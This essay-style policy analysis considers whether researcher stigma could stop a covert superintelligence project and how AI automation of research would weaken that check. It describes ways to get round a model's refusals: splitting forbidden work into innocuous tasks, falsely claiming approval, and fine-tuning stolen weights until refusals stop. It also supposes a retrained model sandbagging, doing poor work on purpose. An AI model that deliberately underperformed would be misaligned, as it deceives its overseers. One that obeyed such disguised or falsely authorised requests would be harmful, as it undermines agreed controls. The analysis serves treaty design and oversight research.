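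A secret project short of chips could make up for them with better algorithms, but it would need researchers to develop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a project had a hundredth of the computing power it needed, algorithms improving at the field's normal pace would close the gap in about four years. If the project's own researchers made progress at a third of that pace, closing the gap would take nearly 13 years, and at a tenth of the pace it would take about 42. Stigma that slowed research from a third to a tenth of the normal pace would therefore add almost 30 years, assuming steady progress and no outside help.

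Progress may not be steady. According to the same draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If the first reader is right, a few brilliant people with ordinary equipment could be enough, and the willingness of individual researchers would matter enormously, but if the second is right, those people would also need a big computing cluster. Scher says the public evidence doesn't show how severely computing power limits AI research.

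A shortage of chips also changes whom a project needs. A company with plenty of computing power can test many mediocre ideas and keep the ones that work. A secret laboratory with 10,000 chips has to choose its experiments carefully, so it needs fewer engineers to run them and better researchers to pick them. Those researchers would be the hardest people to find if stigma had reduced the pool of willing scientists.

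### When AI systems do the research

All of these headcounts assume that people do the research. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the leading AI companies were working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People were still important to it, but he thought the balance would probably shift substantially towards AI within several years. In 2025 the draft treaty cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

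If AI systems did a fifth of the research, a project of 150 people could still need more than 120, because researchers might spend the time saved on other work or on checking the AI systems' output.

If engineering is easier to automate than research judgement, AI will replace Luan's 500 contributors before it replaces his 150 leaders. A covert project would then need far fewer people, but it would still have to find some of the scarcest ones. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of a team of 150, the project would need 15 people, or 0.3% of a field of 5,000. Even at the bottom of Scher's range, where only 50 people were willing, it would have about three candidates for each place. Stigma could stop the project only if none of those 50 knew how to lead the work.

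Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Before that point, he writes, a project needs both human experts and computing power, and afterwards "only compute is needed". That claim is probably too strong for the near future, since somebody would still have to start the project, obtain the chips and decide what the system was for. But officials and managers could do those jobs, and a government can find them without persuading any famous researchers to join.

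### Labour without a conscience to persuade

Stigma can hinder a secret programme only if people object to the work. They may refuse a job offer, ask for more money, hold back their best ideas, resign or tell somebody. An AI system has no career or family relationships for stigma to damage. It also costs the same to run whether or not the public thinks its work is disgraceful, so an employer pays no immorality premium for it.

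Copying widens the difference between human and AI workers. A project that hires 150 people has to find those who mind the work least and pay them enough to stay, and any of them might change their mind next year. A project that uses AI has to find or make only one suitable model, which it can then copy as often as its chips allow. If one copy does the work without objecting, the others almost certainly will too.

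AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that once a company has AI as capable as a person, it can continue its research with fewer people than were needed for earlier secret projects such as Google's work on Project Maven and on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. The group expects only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff to know what the latest system can do. A handful of people in one closed team would find it much harder to organise a protest like the one against Maven.

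*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* responds to the objection that hundreds of people can't keep a secret by arguing that AI systems may keep one better than people can. It asks the reader to imagine working on a secret military project in North Korea, unable to leave the building for years and repeatedly forced to take lie-detector tests. Few countries could treat 150 human researchers like that without losing most of them. But an employer can easily keep a model inside one building, read everything it writes, and erase its memory of yesterday's work.

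Those controls would be less useful against outsiders who got in. A spy who copied a model's files, or the record of its work, could take more information than any defector could remember. Each member of the smaller human staff would also have more responsibility, so losing one person could hurt the project more. But fewer people would know the secret, which lowers the risk of exposure.

### Training models to refuse

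Companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with certain weapons, and a treaty could require companies to train them to refuse forbidden AI research as well. If this training worked on every model, it would be more reliable than stigma among scientists, because every copy of a model would refuse and a recruiter couldn't bribe or threaten something that doesn't need money or fear prison.

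Scher lists refusal as one of several ways to decide which models people may run on monitored chips. Developers could also remove material about AI research from the training data, try to make a finished model "unlearn" the skill, or test whether it can do the work. He says all of these methods currently have significant problems because people keep finding ways around them.

The easiest way around a model's refusal may be to hide the purpose of the work, as Soviet managers did with their staff. A user could divide the project into ordinary-looking tasks, so that the model never had enough information to recognise it. He could also claim that the authorities had approved the work, which the model could not independently check. A company that looked at all of a customer's requests together might notice the pattern. Scher therefore suggests that automated filters should examine everything people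 ask models to do on monitored chips, though he expects some users to disguise their requests.

A model's refusals are even less of an obstacle when the project controls the training. A model refuses because its developer trained it to, so anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, can train it further until it stops refusing. A government that builds its own model can choose not to train it to refuse. It might also steal a company's weights, since Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. It would not need many chips to run the model, because running a model takes far fewer than training one.

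Like criminal penalties, training AI models to refuse is therefore most useful against the weaker groups, such as a few rogue academics who rent a model from a company that monitors its customers.

A state might still struggle to trust a model it had retrained. The model might retain some of its original objection and do poor work on purpose, much as a coerced physicist might withhold his best idea. Managers could test for this by giving the same problem to many copies, or to a different model, and comparing the answers. Deliberately poor work would be harder to detect on questions nobody on the project knew the answer to, including whether the new system was safe.

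### Stopping before the researchers are software

Scher's first suggested defence against automated research is to prevent anyone from developing models that can do it. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do the research, because no known method reliably establishes the most a model can do. The rule also wouldn't apply to models that already exist. The draft treaty would let people keep running those under monitoring, and a government could have copied their weights beforehand.

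A MIRI author wrote that, as far as the author knew, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress in AI, and gave the possibility that this would change as one of the main reasons to agree to a ban soon. Scher expects the change within several years, which would leave little time. If a ban began while people still did most of the research, their refusals could hinder a covert project. If it began after the research was automated, the project might need only a few willing people, whom a government could probably find.

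AI researchers, however, would need chips to run. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s would have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. If inspectors found and removed half of the chips, the project could run only half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments.
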